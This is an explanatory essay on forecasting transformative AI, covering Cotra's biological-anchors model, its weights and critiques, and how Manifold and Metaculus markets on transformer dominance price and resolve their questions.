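The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary on which Cotra gave feedback. They are in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and assume 2020 algorithms. For scale, GPT-3, 2020's most advanced language model, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

| Hypothesis | What it takes as its guide | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
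| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A network with the brain's processing power and a horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | As above, with a horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | As above, with a horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
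| Evolution | The computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the six suggests | – | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is a moment for a model that predicts the next word, but might be months for one that learns to run a company. Training computation is approximately the operations per second of experience, times the seconds in each data point (the horizon), times the number of data points. A horizon a thousand times as long can therefore raise the requirement a thousandfold. The medians of the three network hypotheses are spaced about 300 times apart.

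Counting the brain's operations up to age 32 gives about 10²⁷, which Cotra raised to 10²⁸, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The lower figure also implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would already be transformative, but AlphaStar was not transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time.

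The weights add up to 100%. Each is the probability that a given hypothesis about how much computation transformative AI requires is right. They don't measure whether language models or brain emulations will produce transformative AI first. The 10% remainder is narrower than the "other" category in most surveys because it covers only the possibility that every anchor is too low. The report assigns no weight to a new paradigm that needs *less* computation.

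### From computation to dates

The second half of the model forecasts how much computation a project could afford. After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years.

Together these trends multiply what a project can do by about 2.5 a year (1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32, if algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years). In a rough reconstruction, if a project in 2025 can buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for $1 billion and the largest economy grows by 3% a year, spending reaches its limit around 2042, and the yearly multiplier then falls to about 1.8. The dates below use only the median of each hypothesis.

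| Hypothesis | Year the median becomes affordable | Total weight so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 2039 | 20% |
| Genome | 2041 | 30% |
| Medium horizon | 2047 | 60% |
| Long horizon | 2057 | 80% |
| Evolution | 2072 | 90% |

The total passes 50% in 2047. In Cotra's full model, each hypothesis is a wide distribution, which smooths the steps, and algorithmic progress eventually runs out, which delays the later ones. Epoch AI reports her probabilities of transformative AI as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

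In the rough version, moving the long horizon's 20 points to the short horizon brings the median forward from 2047 to 2041. Moving 20 of the medium horizon's 30 points to "none of these" instead delays it to 2057. Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive version, which change other assumptions along with the weights. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares them with her best guess. The probability of transformative AI by 2036 is 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive version. By 2100, the probabilities are 60%, 80% and 90%. The median is 2090 in the conservative version and 2052 in the best guess.

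### Mixtures

A forecast of this kind is a mixture. If hypothesis *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and transformative AI would arrive by year *t* with probability *Pᵢ*(*t*) if that hypothesis were true, then

P(arrival by *t*) = *w*₁*P*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*t*) + …

The same formula works when the hypotheses are about paradigms. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to "scaled language models are enough", 30% to "a new paradigm is necessary" and 10% to "something else". If these are true, she thinks the chances of arrival by 2035 are 70%, 20% and 10%. Her overall forecast is

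(60% × 70%) + (30% × 20%) + (10% × 10%) = 42% + 6% + 1% = 49%.

If she moves 20 points of weight from the first hypothesis to the second, the overall probability becomes 28% + 10% + 1% = 39%. The change is always the weight moved times the difference between the two hypotheses' probabilities, here 20% × 50 points = 10 points. Two people who disagree about weights will therefore get different dates only to the extent that the hypotheses imply different dates.

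Combining hypotheses can produce a forecast with two separate periods of likely arrival. Suppose one hypothesis puts the arrival of transformative AI between 2028 and 2037 and another puts it between 2060 and 2079, with every year in each range equally likely. With weights of 52% on the first and 48% on the second, the median falls in August 2037. If the weights are swapped, it falls in October 2060. A shift of four percentage points, far smaller than anyone can judge reliably, moves the median by 23 years. With equal weights, any date in the gap is a median, so a forecaster could truthfully report a median of 2048 even though her forecast gives no chance of arrival that year.

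A planner who prepared for 2048 would be too late in one case and far too early in the other. It is better to publish the hypotheses separately, or at least to give probabilities for several dates.

### How evidence moves the weights

Bayes' rule updates the weights on new evidence by multiplying each weight by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then dividing each result by their total so that the new weights add up to 100%. Only the ratios of those probabilities, called likelihood ratios, affect the new weights.

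Suppose researchers find that models trained mostly on quick feedback can complete tasks that take a person a full day. Suppose also that the probability of this finding was 60% if the short-horizon hypothesis is right, 30% if the medium one is and 10% if the long one is. These figures are invented. Multiplying Cotra's weights of 15, 30 and 20 by their ratio, 6 : 3 : 1, gives 90, 90 and 20. If the finding doesn't change the three hypotheses' combined weight of 65%, their new weights are about 29%, 29% and 6.5%. In the rough reconstruction, the probability of arrival by 2041 rises from 30% to 44%.

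A 2021 report that Tom Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy assigns numerical weights to competing hypotheses. Davidson set aside how AGI might work and asked how likely it should seem to someone who knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI. His approaches treat that effort as a series of trials, but differ in what counts as a trial. His central estimate starts with a 30% weight on each of three ways to measure trials (calendar years, researcher-years and computation) and 10% on the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. He chose these weights by intuition, then updated them on the absence of AGI by 2020. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% across plausible inputs.

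To see the updating at work, put the whole 90% on the calendar-year rule. Davidson's central version starts with a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year, and the chance of 64 failures in a row is then 299/363, or 82%. If AGI is impossible, failure was certain. The new weight on "impossible" is therefore

10 / (10 + 90 × 0.82) = 12%.

Sixty-four years without AGI have raised the weight on this hypothesis by only two percentage points, because failure was also likely under the rival hypothesis. Davidson therefore says that the failure so far is not strong evidence for a low probability of AGI by 2036.

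"AGI is impossible" is an unusually convenient residual hypothesis because it makes a definite prediction, which "none of these" usually does not. In the example of the day-long tasks, the finding had a probability of about 31% under the named hypotheses together, but "none of these" gives no basis for choosing between, say, 10% and 90%. The weight on "none of these" falls from 10% to about 3.5% if the finding's probability under it is 10%, and rises to about 25% if that probability is 90%.

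Forecasters often leave the residual weight unchanged when news arrives. This assumes that the unnamed possibilities predicted the news exactly as well as the named ones did on average. Cotra's version of "none of these" is slightly easier to test, because if every anchor is too low, scaling up 2020's methods to the sizes in her table should not produce a transformative model. But testing this prediction takes decades, and it gives little indication of what to expect in the meantime.

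### Cotra's revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that the modelling exercise in 2020 left her with a roughly 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and that her probabilities fluctuated a lot. By 2022 she had moved to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050.

Cotra's increase from 15% to 35% for transformative AI by 2036 roughly triples the odds. Evidence would have the same effect if it were three times as likely when transformative AI arrives by then as when it does not. According to Cotra, the main reasons were a lower bar for what would be transformative, the possibility of training on short horizons, and surprisingly fast progress. Training on short horizons moves weight from one hypothesis to another, while a lower bar reduces the requirement under all of them, so her median would have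 moved even if the weights had stayed the same. Regulation and the need for huge investments lowered her probability.

Her new figures imply a yearly probability that dips between 2026 and 2030. She had also put about 10% on arrival by 2026, which left only 5 points for the next four years, followed by 20 points for the six years to 2036. One commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* called the dip unjustified. It seems more likely to have come from picking a round number for each date without comparing them, but a forecaster could also expect a dip if they thought scaling would either succeed quickly, while spending is still growing fast, or stall until something else comes along. The same commenter pointed out that if transformative AI had not arrived by 2036, her figures implied a 23% chance of it in the next four years (15 points out of the remaining 65).

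In 2020, Cotra assumed that the data a model needs grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that it should grow in direct proportion, so a model 100 times as large needs 100 times as much data, rather than about 40 times as much. That raises the compute that the network hypotheses require. A commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that brains have little data and make up for it with size, so a model trained on plenty of data might need far fewer parameters than a brain-sized network to match a person.

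### Are the anchors rivals?

The hypotheses are mutually exclusive only if each one is about the *smallest* amount of computation that would be enough, because if 10³² FLOP is enough, then 10⁴¹ FLOP is too.

David Roodman, who reviewed the report in April 2020, objected more deeply to the "ecumenical" way Cotra averaged the anchors, as *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* summarises. If the anchors are uncertain measurements of one quantity, the usual Bayesian method is to multiply their distributions together. When the errors are independent and normally distributed, the result is an average that gives more weight to the more precise estimates and is less uncertain than any of them.

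Treating estimates as rival hypotheses rather than independent measurements can make an early arrival look much more likely. For example, two estimates might put the requirement at 10³² and 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. If they are equally weighted rival hypotheses, the combined distribution is centred on 10³⁴ with a standard deviation of 2.8 orders of magnitude, and there is a 16% chance that less than 10³¹ would be enough. If they are independent measurements, the centre is the same, but the standard deviation falls to 1.4 and the chance to 2%.

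Cotra's method seems better for the lifetime and evolution anchors, because she presented them as competing hypotheses rather than as two noisy estimates of the same quantity. The lifetime figure is relevant if machines can learn about as efficiently as children, and the evolution figure if engineers have to repeat the evolutionary search that produced children. Combining the two into a confident estimate in the middle would describe neither case. Roodman's criticism is stronger for the three neural network hypotheses, which differ only in an unknown horizon length that could lie anywhere on a continuous scale.

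Because the evolution anchor is so large, people also treated it as an upper limit on how much compute could be necessary. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that evolution needed an environment as well as nervous systems, and that simulating an environment would take far more compute than storing text or running an Atari game. If so, more weight belongs on "none of these".

### Did the weights follow from the evidence?

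A forecaster who chooses seven weights can get almost any median she likes. Cotra's results were close to her overall view in 2020. She may have based that view on the model, or she may have adjusted the weights until the answer looked right, and readers can't tell which from the published numbers. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she was open about how provisional the inputs were.

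Adjusting weights to fit other beliefs isn't always a mistake. Marius Hobbhahn, who later published his own version of the model, says in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that he altered his weights to allow for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out, and that readers should look only at his final distribution. He is candid about this, but his weights are no longer probabilities of the hypotheses, so nobody could update them with Bayes' rule or compare them with Cotra's.

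One reviewer of the draft defended the framework because it assumes very little. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can enter a higher requirement and a slower rate of improvement, and still use the rest. On this view, people should put their own numbers into the model rather than average its output with other forecasts. But a framework that can accommodate any opinion is a way of working out what that opinion implies, so its output is only as good as the numbers people enter.

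Argument may not lead people to agree on the inputs either. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, Cotra said that persistent large disagreements about AI dates mostly depend on dozens of background assumptions, so each side should expect the other to be hard to persuade. Her example was a questioner who thought she gave too much weight to a long-horizon hypothesis.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method. He argued that machines will not reach intelligence the way biology did, so the brain's computation is almost useless for predicting when they will. The spread of the anchors gives his view some support, since the lifetime and evolution medians differ by a factor of ten trillion. He expected a paradigm change that no forecast of steadily improving algorithms could capture, much as nobody could build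 an aeroplane in 1900 at any price but many people could by 1920.

Karnofsky, who then helped to lead Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a precise estimate. Cotra's argument required only that brute-force training would probably work by some date if nothing better came first, not that transformative AI would come from scaled-up 2020 methods. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky stressed conclusions that depend on fewer estimates, such as that models would soon be comparable in size to the human brain, and that even the most demanding requirements would probably become affordable this century.

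Yudkowsky had anticipated Karnofsky's reply. He argued that if everyone expects something better to come first, a distribution centred on 2050 is predictably too late and should be earlier. He seems to be right. Suppose Cotra's model gives a 47% chance by 2050, and some other route has an independent 20% chance of succeeding by then. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.53 × 0.8), or 58%. Karnofsky's reply therefore supports using the anchors as a bound, but not using 2052 as the median. Cotra herself thought her model's probabilities were too low for distant dates, for this reason, and too high for near ones, because of unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation.

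### What happened next

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, finds that progress did come mainly from more computation, and that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described has occurred. The invention of reasoning models around 2024 visibly bent a trend, but not one Cotra was measuring. Yudkowsky also argued more broadly that either deep learning would succeed early or a new paradigm would arrive before the 2050s, and Scott Alexander, who wrote the retrospective, still thinks that argument looks sound.

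The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had written that she'd spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her chief source was a study in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, on the ground that researchers couldn't optimise for it directly. Later estimates for frontier models put the gain at about 200% a year, against the 30% she had assumed. Counting hardware and spending as well, Alexander reports growth of 10.7 times a year where her forecast had 3.6. (The trends given earlier imply only 2.5, presumably because Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025.)

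The table shows how long training compute would take to grow from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to the medians of five hypotheses at each growth rate, if that rate continued.

| Hypothesis | Years after GPT-3, at 3.6 times a year | Years after GPT-3, at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 9 | 5 |
| Short horizon | 16 | 9 |
| Medium horizon | 21 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 25 | 14 |
| Evolution | 32 | 17 |

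Changing the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by ten years, which is more than the gap between the short and medium horizons in either column. The growth rate therefore matters more than the weights, which people argued about for years. Alexander likewise notes that keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis barely changes the result, since the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. Hobbhahn had identified part of the problem when he criticized the model as overconfident for treating quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress as fixed values, when they should have been distributions too.

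Effective computation growing 10.7-fold a year increases by a factor of 1.5 million in six years, which puts it at about 10²⁹ in 2026, above the lifetime anchor's median. Transformative AI hasn't arrived. If the probability of its not arriving by now was 30% under the lifetime hypothesis and close to 100% under the others, the weight on the lifetime hypothesis falls from 5% to 1.6%. The rest of the forecast hardly changes because that weight was already so small.

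The evidence about horizons is harder to interpret. Alexander considers the "seconds" version refuted, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and are now moving from tasks that take hours to tasks that take a day, without being AGI. But the length of task a model can complete is not the same as the horizon over which it needed feedback in training. If quick feedback is enough to produce a model that can work for hours, the same progress could equally support the short-horizon hypothesis, as it did in Cotra's own update.

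Whether 2052 was wrong is still an open question. Alexander judges it against current forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computation now centre on the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers as of early 2026 gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. They also warn that almost no forecasts of this kind have resolved, so the newer models have hardly been tested either.

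### What replaced the anchors

Recent forecasting models start from what AI systems can do. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates the length of software tasks that AI systems complete with 80% reliability. If that length doubles every 170 days, it would grow from less than half an hour to one month in about four years, which is between eight and nine doublings, or a factor of nearly 400. AI research might start to speed up substantially at that point.

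AI Futures Project's model keeps more of Cotra's structure. It still estimates how much effective computation a milestone requires, but the milestone is the automated coder. The original version based this requirement on measured time horizons, whereas Cotra used brains and genomes. In addition to time horizons, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three can be checked every few months, unlike biological estimates such as the computation performed by nematodes.

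In both cases, a change of paradigm gets no separate weight. A better paradigm would appear as a trend that bends upwards, and the exhaustion of the present one as a trend that flattens. Redwood Research allows for both, since it thinks much faster improvement is plausible and expects the growth of computation to slow near the end of the four years. But a change in the trend poorly represents the hypothesis that language models are a dead end, which, according to Alexander, most people who still expect distant dates believe. A reader who takes that hypothesis seriously would need to add it herself. If a trend model gives a 60% chance by 2035, and she puts a 30% weight on a dead end that would leave only a 10% chance by then, her own forecast is (70% × 60%) + (30% × 10%), or 45%.

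## Bets and markets on the transformer: who decides which paradigm won

A forecaster who assigns a 30% probability to language models being a dead end may wait decades to find out whether they are. A bet with a fixed date gives an answer sooner, if both sides agree on what counts as winning.

By autumn 2022 the computer scientists Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush had made such a bet about the transformer. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market that copies their wager, states the proposition that a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks at the start of 2027. Frankle bet for it and Rush bet against it. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, compares each token (a word or part of a word) with others in the text and draws most on the relevant ones.

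Rush explained his side of the bet in a 2022 interview with the linguist Chris Potts (*Podcast episode*). S4, an early state-space model, was doing well on several tasks. While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, Rush had also concluded that nothing important about their core was different, and he wondered whether that would still be true five years later. He called himself an optimist about science and wanted to believe that somebody in a lab with a small budget could invent something radically new.

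Rush still expected to lose, for good reasons. Anyone who trains a very large model has to plan years ahead, so they avoid big changes even if a better architecture exists. Chip makers then build hardware to suit transformers, which makes rivals harder to try. Rush also thought it would be quite a coincidence if the architecture that runs fastest on today's chips were also the smartest. A win for Frankle would therefore show that transformers were dominant when the bet was settled, but it would provide little evidence about whether a rival would have sufficed.

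The proposition leaves "Transformer-like" undefined. Rush told Potts he wasn't sure whether diffusion models, which start from noise and refine it in steps, would count if they consisted mostly of transformer blocks, and that he would have to talk to Frankle. A Manifold trader who asked Rush about mixtures of experts, which use only some of their sub-networks at each step, reported that they count if the experts are transformers. The important case is now hybrids such as Jamba, which mixes attention with state-space layers. Another trader asked about them, but the proposition doesn't settle whether they count.

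### Two prices for one wager

In May 2024, will_aldred and elifland posted almost the same proposition on the forecasting site Metaculus, under the title *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*. The question's tags include a misspelling of Frankle's name, so it probably refers to the wager. Metaculus combines the probabilities its users state, while Manifold users trade shares with play money called mana.

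| Date | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 72% (13 forecasters) | – |
| February 2025 | 90% (16 forecasters) | – |
| August 2025 | – | 56% (126 traders) |
| October 2025 | 98% (19 forecasters) | – |
| April 2026 | – | 64% (129 traders) |

Manifold's latest figure is 34 points below Metaculus's, although its wording, "Transformer-like", is looser than Metaculus's "transformer" and should by itself have made the figure higher. But forecasters also have to guess whether hybrids will count when the question is resolved, and that guess alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose two forecasters agree that an ordinary transformer has a 50% chance of leading on the day, a hybrid 48% and something else 2%. The first is sure that hybrids will count, and answers 98%. The second gives that ruling only a 30% chance, and answers 50% + (48% × 30%), or about 64%.

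An older pair of questions gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from the sites themselves. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art for language* (2020) concerned December 2025. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* covered almost the same date but had clearer rules. "No" required an architecture at least as different from the transformer as the transformer was from recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time, and a tie counted as "Yes".

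Those rules favour "Yes", yet about a year before the deadline its probability was only 68% on Manifold (55 traders), compared with 87% on Metaculus (62 forecasters). If Manifold's traders are usually about 19 points less confident than Metaculus's forecasters a year out, that difference explains more than half of the 34-point gap on the wager and leaves 15 points for doubts about the ruling. This is a crude estimate from one pair of questions. By late 2025, close to the deadline, the probabilities were 97% on Manifold and 94% on Metaculus.

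Manifold's lower price is hard to defend as a forecast. Someone who bought "Yes" at 64% in April 2026 would gain 56% in a little over eight months if Frankle won. If mana were money, people who believed the 98% figure would probably have bought enough to raise the price. One trader gave up a bet on "No" after concluding that researchers were mostly abandoning the search for new architectures in favour of better training methods. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found no non-transformer among the top ten models on major benchmarks.

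The 98% isn't precise either. In early November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave transformers a 94% chance of still leading that December and a 98% chance of leading thirteen months later. The December question had the nearer date and the broader description ("transformer derived"), so its probability should normally have been higher. It was higher in October 2024, when that question, which Matthew Barnett wrote, was at 85% and the newer one was at 72%. Different people answered the two questions, and with only 19 forecasters, a few new ones can move the result by several points.

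### Questions that sound alike

Other Manifold markets seem to be about the same disagreement but have very different prices. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* was at 51% at the start of February 2026 and 44% three weeks later. The market on whether language models are capable of reaching AGI was at 60% in February 2025. *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?* was at 31% in February 2026.

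Much of this spread follows from the wording. "Capable" is a "would suffice" claim, which can be true even if something else gets there first, so its price should be higher. The robotic market resolves "No" if there is no robotic AGI by 2100, while the market on the first AGI cancels all bets if none arrives by 2049. Prices of 31% in the robotic market and 44% in the first-AGI market would be consistent if traders gave robotic AGI a 70% chance (31/44) of arriving by 2100 and thought transformers equally likely to be the path in both cases.

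The promised cancellation may not happen. According to Manifold's FAQ, only moderators and staff can cancel a market, and creators shouldn't count on them to do so. A trader who doubts she will get her mana back has to treat the price as partly unconditional.

Thin trading explains some of the rest. In Manifold's market on whether language models are capable of AGI, a single purchase of 500 mana, half of what new users get free, moved the price from 40% to 65%. The price was 48% in December 2024, 75% the following April and 74% in June. Traders may have responded to better models, but a reader can't separate that from the effect of a few large bets. The robotic market is far thinner, with eight traders and about 140 mana of trading.

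The capability market's price can also be distorted because "Yes" can pay out much sooner than "No". "Yes" can win as soon as a language model becomes an AGI. "No" can win only when people understand intelligence well enough to rule out every possible language model, and one trader complained that this will effectively never happen. Suppose traders put the chance at 50%, expect "Yes" to pay in 10 years and "No" in 70, and value mana 3% less for each year they wait. A share of "Yes" is then worth 0.5/1.03¹⁰ = 0.372 to them, and a share of "No" 0.5/1.03⁷⁰ = 0.063. The two are equally good bargains when "Yes" costs 0.372/(0.372 + 0.063), or about 85%, which is 35 points above the traders' own estimate.

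The market's creator had warned of this bias and an opposite one. A trader who expects AGI built from language models to kill everyone has little use for mana she would win in that future, so she will underpay for "Yes". Manifold now lends users mana against their existing bets, which should reduce how much mana they have tied up while they wait.

Some differences are hard to explain by any of this. In April 2026, the wager market implied a 36% chance that transformers would lose their lead in language by the following January. That same month, Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* implied a 15% chance that they would lose dominance in most of language, vision, multimodal learning and time series, with a deadline a year later. The second market had six traders, so it is more likely that nobody compared the two than that traders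 expected transformers to lose their lead in language and keep it in the other fields.

### More than half of the mixing

The market on the first AGI has unusually detailed resolution criteria. A model counts as a transformer if attention does most of its "inter-token information mixing", meaning how one part of the input influences another. A hybrid counts if attention accounts for more than half of the parameters in the relevant layers. If the answer is ambiguous or the developer hasn't published enough to tell, the market resolves according to the developer's own description.

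The criteria count "linear attention" as attention and state-space layers as something else. The two can be the same calculation. In attention, each token has a query (what it is looking for), a key (what it offers to other tokens) and a value (the information it passes on). These are lists of numbers in a real model, but single numbers are enough to show the point. Suppose that two tokens have keys 1 and 2 and values 3 and 4, and that the current query is 5. Linear attention multiplies the query by each key and value and adds the results:

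(5 × 1 × 3) + (5 × 2 × 4) = 55.

A model that keeps a running summary can instead add up each key times its value as it reads, and multiply by the query at the end:

5 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 4) = 5 × 11 = 55.

The second version works like a simple state-space layer that forgets nothing. Ordinary attention can't be collapsed this way, because it applies a function that depends on all the scores together. So the sharpest technical boundary is between ordinary and linear attention, while the market's boundary is between linear attention and state-space layers.

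This matters for real hybrids. The shares below come from counting layers, on the assumption that all layers have about the same number of mixing parameters.

| Model | How it mixes tokens | Attention's share | Transformer under the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Granite 4.0-H (2025) | Nine Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer | 10% | No |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) | Three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer | 25% or 100% | Depends on what DeltaNet is |
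| Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (2025) | Three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each full attention layer | 25% or 100% | Depends in the same way |
| Falcon-H1R (2026), from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute | Attention and Mamba-2 side by side in every layer | Needs a count within each layer | Unclear |

Gated DeltaNet keeps a running summary and corrects it as new tokens arrive. Researchers often describe it as linear attention, and a judge who accepted that description would count all of Qwen3-Next as attention. But RWKV, which the criteria name as a non-transformer, has used a related correction rule since 2025. A judge who followed that example would count only 25% of Qwen3-Next as attention. Kimi's version has "attention" in its name, which might be enough for it to count as attention under the fallback rule.

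Counting parameters is also only one way to measure how much a model mixes architectures. The computation in ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length, while in a state-space layer it grows in proportion to the length. Suppose a hybrid has nine state-space layers and one attention layer, all with the same number of parameters, and each needs the same amount of computation on a text of 1,000 tokens. On 100,000 tokens, each state-space layer needs 100 times as much computation and the attention layer 10,000 times as much. Attention then does 10,000/10,900, or 92%, of the computation with 10% of the parameters.

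The fallback may decide the market anyway, because leading AI companies publish little about the internal design of their best models. A company that wants to look innovative might call its system "post-transformer", while a rival with the same design might call its own an improved transformer. IBM describes Granite 4.0-H as a hybrid of Mamba and transformer, which fits neither of the rule's labels.

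Other markets would classify the same model differently. Suppose a design like Granite's became dominant. It would fail the test for the first AGI, but it would probably pass in the robotic market, whose criteria allow attention to be combined with recurrent and other layers. It would also have had a good chance in the market for 2026, as long as the market's creator still recognised it as a modified transformer. But a market on new frontier architectures, which stood at 27% on Manifold in April 2026, counts a "significant fusion" of a transformer with something else as new.

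People and programs interpret the same criteria differently. One automated trader in the last of these markets put the chance at 35% and named Falcon-H1R and Jamba-style models as candidates. Another, quoted in a later copy of the market on Manifold, put it at 75% on the grounds that Mamba-3, released in March 2026, already met every condition.

### Which part is the core?

AGI may also be a system of several models. In that case, the creator of the market on the first AGI will look for the model that does the majority of the reasoning and planning. If a transformer does 40% of it, a state-space model 35% and a diffusion model 25%, no model has a majority. It is also unclear how anyone would measure those shares. A trader in the robotic market similarly objected to the phrase "at its core", since many systems have no single core.

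Manifold's *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs) lead us to achieving Artificial* tries to define what counts as a language model through examples. A language model with added memory, image and audio models, or programs that evaluate its output still counts. If Google reached AGI with a system like AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, that would not count, even if a language model wrote the system's text.

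AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solves olympiad mathematics problems, falls between these examples. A language model suggests steps, a search method descended from AlphaGo's explores them, and the program Lean checks the resulting proofs. Someone could reasonably call any of the three the core of the system.

### Is a language model that runs code neuro-symbolic?

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, count AlphaProof as neuro-symbolic, a term they use for any framework that supports neural networks with reasoning mechanisms. Like Scientific American's usage, this includes a language model that calls a code interpreter. In a footnote they concede that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true. They argue that people don't always acknowledge the symbolic part,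 and so believe that language models reason better than they do.

The opposing view is that an interpreter is a tool. A mathematician who uses a calculator is still doing the mathematics. Likewise, if a language model decides which program to write, runs it and works out what the answer means, the intelligence is mostly in the language model. The Manifold creator's ruling on memory and evaluators follows this view.

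Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad give it some support. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached the silver-medal standard. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard while writing its proofs in ordinary language, without a formal prover. At least for those problems, the model did not need a symbolic engine during the competition.

Marcus could still reply that symbolic programs help during training. AlphaProof learned by having Lean check its proof attempts, and companies commonly train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. A model could then work without the checker only because it had been trained with one. Supporters of scaling would say that the checker is simply a good source of training data.

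Both sides could claim the same machine as a win. Suppose the first AGI is a transformer that writes and runs programs and checks its proofs in Lean. If Marcus had given neuro-symbolic systems 90% and a supporter of scaling had given language models 90%, each would say the result had vindicated their forecast. Their probabilities add up to 180%, but they might have expected the same kind of system.

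The broad definition also makes it almost impossible to refute Belle and Marcus's claim that neuro-symbolic AI is probably necessary for progress, though not sufficient. An AGI that can do most economically valuable work must be able to use a computer, which includes running programs. If running programs makes a system neuro-symbolic, the probability that AGI will be neuro-symbolic, if it arrives, is close to 100% whatever happens in research. The narrower claim that engineers will have to build explicit rules or logic into the system itself is more useful to forecast because it could turn out to be false.

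Manifold's *Will scaling transformers lead to a 60% score on ARC-AGI-2?* shows how hard it is to enforce the narrower version. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles, and in February 2026 traders put the chance of a yes at 98%. To count, the model must be a "plain transformer", with no tree search or neuro-symbolic logic, and either an independent organisation must verify the result or anyone must be able to rerun it. But an outside organisation that runs a company's model through an interface can verify only the score, not whether the company's servers run a search or a program behind the answer.

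Better criteria would replace the label with three checkable questions: whether the system runs symbolic programs while it works, whether such programs supplied feedback in training, and whether it still counts as AGI with them switched off. The answers can go on a separate axis from the architecture, as in the joint tables described earlier. A forecaster could then give "yes" probabilities of 95%, 90% and 60% on the three questions without deciding whether the winner is a language model or a neuro-symbolic system.

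### Exclusive and independent answers

A platform's answer format can also affect what a price means. Metaculus designed its multiple-choice questions for topics where exactly one option will occur, and accepts a forecast only if the probabilities add up to 100%. If a forecaster's numbers total 98.5%, as in an example from Metaculus, an "Auto-sum" button spreads the missing 1.5% over her options in proportion to the probabilities she gave them.

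The creator of a Manifold market can make the answers share 100%, so that buying one lowers the others, or make each answer a separate yes-or-no question. The answers are independent in Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs*. In November 2025 its four traders put the probability that the best AI system would still be a recognisable transformer language model at 80% for January 2027 and 52% for January 2030. These probabilities can total 132% because both answers can be true.

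Answers that are traded independently can still be logically linked, though. Manifold's *When will a non-Transformer model become the top open source LLM?* has a series of deadlines, each of which includes the ones before it. In November 2025 the probabilities were 20% for 2025 or earlier, 60% for 2026, 63% for 2027, and rising to 70% for 2030. These imply a 40% chance that it happens in 2026 but only a 3% chance that it happens in 2027, a drop that few people would defend if asked directly.

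Those prices are coherent because they never fall as the deadline gets later. The format doesn't guarantee this, so coherence depends on somebody noticing when prices are inconsistent and trading on it. Suppose "2027 or earlier" fell to 55% while "2026 or earlier" stayed at 60%. A trader could buy "Yes" on the first for 55 mana and "No" on the second for 40. She would get back at least 100 mana for the 95 she spent, and 200 if the new model took the lead during 2027.

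Small probabilities cause another problem. According to a post on Manifold, when people later add mana to an independent market to make it harder to move, much of that mana is lost if the market's answers are far from 50%. The loss would be greatest for an entry such as brain emulation at 1%.

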